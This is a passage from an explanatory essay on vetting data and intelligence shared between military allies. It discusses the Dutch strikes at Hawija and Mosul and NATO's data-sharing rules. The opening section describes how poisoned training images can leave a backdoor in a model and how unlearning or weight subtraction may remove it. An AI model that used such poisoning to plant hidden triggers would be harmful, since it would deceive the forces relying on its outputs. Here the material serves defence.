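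Removing data from a trained model is much harder, because training spreads the data's influence across the weights. The dependable method is to retrain from a clean starting point without the bad data. This requires the original dataset, a complete list of the bad items and enough computing power. The receiver then has to replace every copy of the model on drones and aircraft.

*Machine unlearning* means trying to remove the influence of chosen training examples without full retraining. Much of the research concerns people who want their private data removed. *Corrective unlearning* applies it to false or poisoned data, and was still unreliable in 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, describes tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the list of examples to forget contained only poisoned ones. Existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour the poison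 had caused, across several kinds of attack and model.

The receiver will rarely have a complete list of the bad data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when less than 80% of the bad data has been identified. Full retraining does not solve this either, because the unidentified items stay in the training set. If Kish's images include 250 poisoned pictures and the Americans find 200 of them, the remaining 50 may still be enough for a working backdoor.

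Building the list from provenance records is cruder but safer, because the Americans can leave out everything from a camera that an intruder controlled. They lose some good pictures but also remove poisoned ones that no detector has found.

Sometimes the training data is no longer available, or Kish trained the model and never shared it. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method for this situation. The receiver collects a small set of examples with the suspected kind of corruption and briefly trains the model on them, which makes the fault stronger. The change in the weights shows roughly which direction the fault lies in, and the receiver then moves the original weights the opposite way. If *θ* is the original set of weights and *θ*′ the set after the extra training, the corrected weights are:

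*θ* − *λ*(*θ*′ − *θ*)

*λ* controls how far the method goes. The examples need not come from the original training data, but they must reflect the right kind of corruption, so the method is better suited to a known labelling fault than to a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

The receiver can make removal easier before it accepts anything. It can save a copy of the model before adding each partner's data, or train a separate model on each partner's data and have the models vote, so that removing Kish's data means dropping one model. Easier removal also raises the threshold. If a bad batch would cause a loss of 20 when replacing the model takes months but only 2 when it takes a day, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 33%. The Americans could then accept a batch with a 10% chance of being bad, with no change in Kish or in their checks. The lower loss applies only to faults they are likely to notice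 in time, which excludes a backdoor that first appears in battle, because the damage is done before anyone starts retraining.

### The Dutch strike on Hawija

Around midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a car-bomb factory run by the Islamic State (ISIS) in Hawija, Iraq. Explosives stored there caused a second, much larger blast that reached far beyond the target. The official Dutch inquiry put the civilian death toll at 70 or more, while *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the peace organisation PAX, puts it at 85 or more. The case shows what can happen when a receiver has to act on intelligence it cannot assess for itself, although it involved no AI and no deceptive partner.

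The Netherlands had joined the American-led coalition at short notice and had no intelligence of its own on the target. The Dutch detachment relied completely on American intelligence, which its team at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar could hardly assess independently. The Dutch cabinet's *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) quotes the inquiry's main conclusion that the intelligence services had failed to notice a large quantity of explosives. The inquiry also found that the commander had knowingly taken a risk.

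The central claim in the intelligence, that ISIS was using the site to build car bombs, was apparently right. Further corroboration of that claim would have made the Dutch more confident without making the strike safer. They lacked reliable information on how much explosive was there and who was living nearby. A receiver therefore has to apply its threshold to every claim that the action depends on, since strong evidence for one claim can lead it to overlook weak evidence for the others.

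The coalition's damage estimate allowed for one possible civilian death in a daytime attack and none at night. The inquiry by the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025) found that the calculation did not include secondary explosions, which doctrine only required the commander to be aware of. A Dutch minister later told parliament that experts had assessed this risk from the estimated quantity of explosives, but the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had estimated the quantity before the attack. In an email published by The Intercept (2022), an American involved in the targeting defended the estimate as "perfectly accurate" and pointed out that the method leaves out secondary explosions. The estimate may well have been correct under the method's rules, but secondary explosions killed most of the victims.

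Secrecy also kept a caveat from the Dutch. The American military investigation, *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations*, records that the CIA agreed with the choice of target but noted possible collateral damage because of the adjacent residential area. The two Dutch officers who could veto the strike, known as Red Card Holders, never saw this remark, and the Americans blacked it out of the copy of the investigation they sent to the Netherlands in 2016. The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija concluded that nobody had deliberately kept the warning from the Dutch, since such information normally stayed within the Five Eyes, but the effect on the Dutch was the same as if someone had. The commission also found no sign that the American planners had doubted the target.

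Some of the missing information was public. The International Organization for Migration had reported that displaced people were arriving in Hawija, and the inquiry found it very plausible that some were sheltering in buildings near the factory. The inquiry also thought a well-prepared detachment should have known that people in Iraqi cities live as well as work in such industrial zones. This information did not depend on American intelligence, so it could have been used to partly check that intelligence.

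The Red Card Holders took one useful precaution by asking the Americans to move the attack from 9 p.m. to just before midnight, when fewer people would be on the streets. But the Netherlands had no intelligence officer or legal adviser at the centre, although the Americans had listed both in the staffing. Denmark had both, and they assessed proposed Danish strikes. The Dutch cabinet accepts that its staffing created more risk than necessary, but points out that the inquiry did not conclude that better staffing would have changed the outcome. That seems fair, because an extra officer could not have read about explosives that no service had noticed. But the officer could have asked how much explosive the Americans expected and what that figure was based on.

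The Dutch used to let a strike go ahead unless a Red Card Holder stopped it. In future operations, a *National Approval Authority*, supported by at least a lawyer and an intelligence specialist, will have to approve each strike. Requiring explicit approval suits decisions about data when accepting bad data would do far more harm than refusing good data. The cabinet also promised to tell parliament when Dutch forces would be unable to see enough of their partners' intelligence, though it considers some dependence unavoidable for a country the size of the Netherlands.

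The inquiry later examined a Dutch video of the destruction, which the defence ministry had believed lost. The video sharpened several of the inquiry's conclusions but left the main one unchanged. In January 2026, the defence minister apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). Based on the inquiry's findings, "incomplete" would describe the intelligence better than "inaccurate". The government still held in 2025 that the strike was lawful, a question the inquiry left to the courts.

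### When good intelligence gets old

In March 2016, the Dutch bombed a building at the University of Mosul that the coalition had identified as an ISIS headquarters. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Afronding intern onderzoek geweldsaanwending Mosul, Irak, 22 maart 2016* (2026) concludes that the building was probably housing and that the strike very likely killed seven civilians. The intelligence was seven weeks old but within the coalition's time limit, and the Dutch had no information that contradicted it.

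Reports become less reliable as they age. Suppose a report about a building has a 3% chance of being wrong on the day it is made, and each day there is a 1% chance that the building's use changes. The chance that the report is wrong is 4.0% after one day, which is below the 4.8% threshold, but rises to 4.9% after two days and 41% after 50 days. The Netherlands now plans to decide for itself, before each operation, how old intelligence may be. The limit will depend partly on the type of target, because a building's use can change faster than its nature. A report about who lives in a dormitory may therefore be wrong after seven weeks, when a report identifying a bunker would still be correct.

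The ministry also asked US Central Command, which ran the campaign, to reconsider its 2017 finding that the reports of civilian deaths were not credible. By then, the Dutch had interviewed witnesses and visited the site. In September 2025, the command kept its finding and gave no substantive explanation. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* observes that the expectation to trust partners' information is not mutual. It calls for countries outside the Five Eyes to set a minimum amount of information they must have before joining a strike.

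### NATO's rules for sharing and use

NATO would need rules on what a sender must disclose before its members could set such a minimum together. In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, said that the 32 members were sharing commercial intelligence, such as companies' satellite data, through exceptions and workarounds. Military Times reports that he called for new data-use policies, classification guides, contract frameworks and rules on who may receive what. The technology chief of the Pentagon's AI office had already said that sharing with industry and foreign partners was more of a policy challenge than a technical one (Vergun, 2024, *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging*).

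Lynch said that data processed by AI raises further questions: whose model to use, and with what training data, documented assumptions, confidence threshold and context. The answers would be very useful for vetting. For example, if Kish reports a tank with 92% confidence but also states that the model was trained only on summer images from the coast, the Americans know that the 92% means little for a snow-covered valley. Hawija suggests that documenting an assumption helps only if someone has to check whether it holds before the data is used. The main omission in the damage estimate there was already a known part of the method.

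Lynch also wants commercial and national partners across NATO to use one common AI model and interface. A common interface would save time and prevent misunderstandings, but if members also shared a model, they would share its mistakes, so their agreement could be weaker evidence that a report is correct. NATO could standardise how models report their results and still let members use different models.

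### The political cost of vetting

Strict vetting takes time, and some data loses its value during the check. If a drone will arrive in four minutes, a ten-minute check finishes too late. Strict vetting can also offend partners. If the Americans hold Kish's pictures for two months but accept British ones immediately, Kish's officers may feel distrusted and send less. The Dutch cabinet calls mutual trust in partners and their methods fundamental to military operations. A small member may also hesitate to question a large one whose aircraft and satellites it depends on.

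The threshold can include lost goodwill as part of the loss from refusing good data. If lost goodwill raises that loss from 1 to 2 while the loss from accepting bad data stays at 20, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. The receiver should record the goodwill part separately from the rest of the loss, so that a commander can see how much extra risk is being accepted for the sake of diplomacy. Goodwill should count for very little when the data will be used for a strike.

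A common answer to these problems is to agree on standards in advance and apply them to every member. Kish has less reason to take offence at a check that American and British data must also pass. Members can also build agreed checks into their software before an operation, so they don't have to argue about each report as it arrives. Hawija is good evidence for checking the strongest members' data too, since the gap there was in intelligence from the partner with the most resources. The Dutch have proposed something similar for civilian harm. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) describes their plan for letters of intent, in which countries that often fight together would settle such matters before an operation.

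Shared standards address the complaint about unequal treatment better than the complaint about speed, because applying the same checks to every partner does not make the checks faster. Data from a partner with old cameras will still fail more often under the same rules, and the partner may resent this. A standard that 32 countries must agree on could be weak, and if it described every check, an intruder who read it would learn what to avoid.

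It would therefore be sensible to standardise what senders must document, how soon receivers must reply and how a sender can challenge a refusal. Each country could keep its reference images secret and set its own thresholds, since it bears the losses. The Americans could make the arrangement easier for Kish to accept by sending their own images through it first and showing Kish which ones failed.
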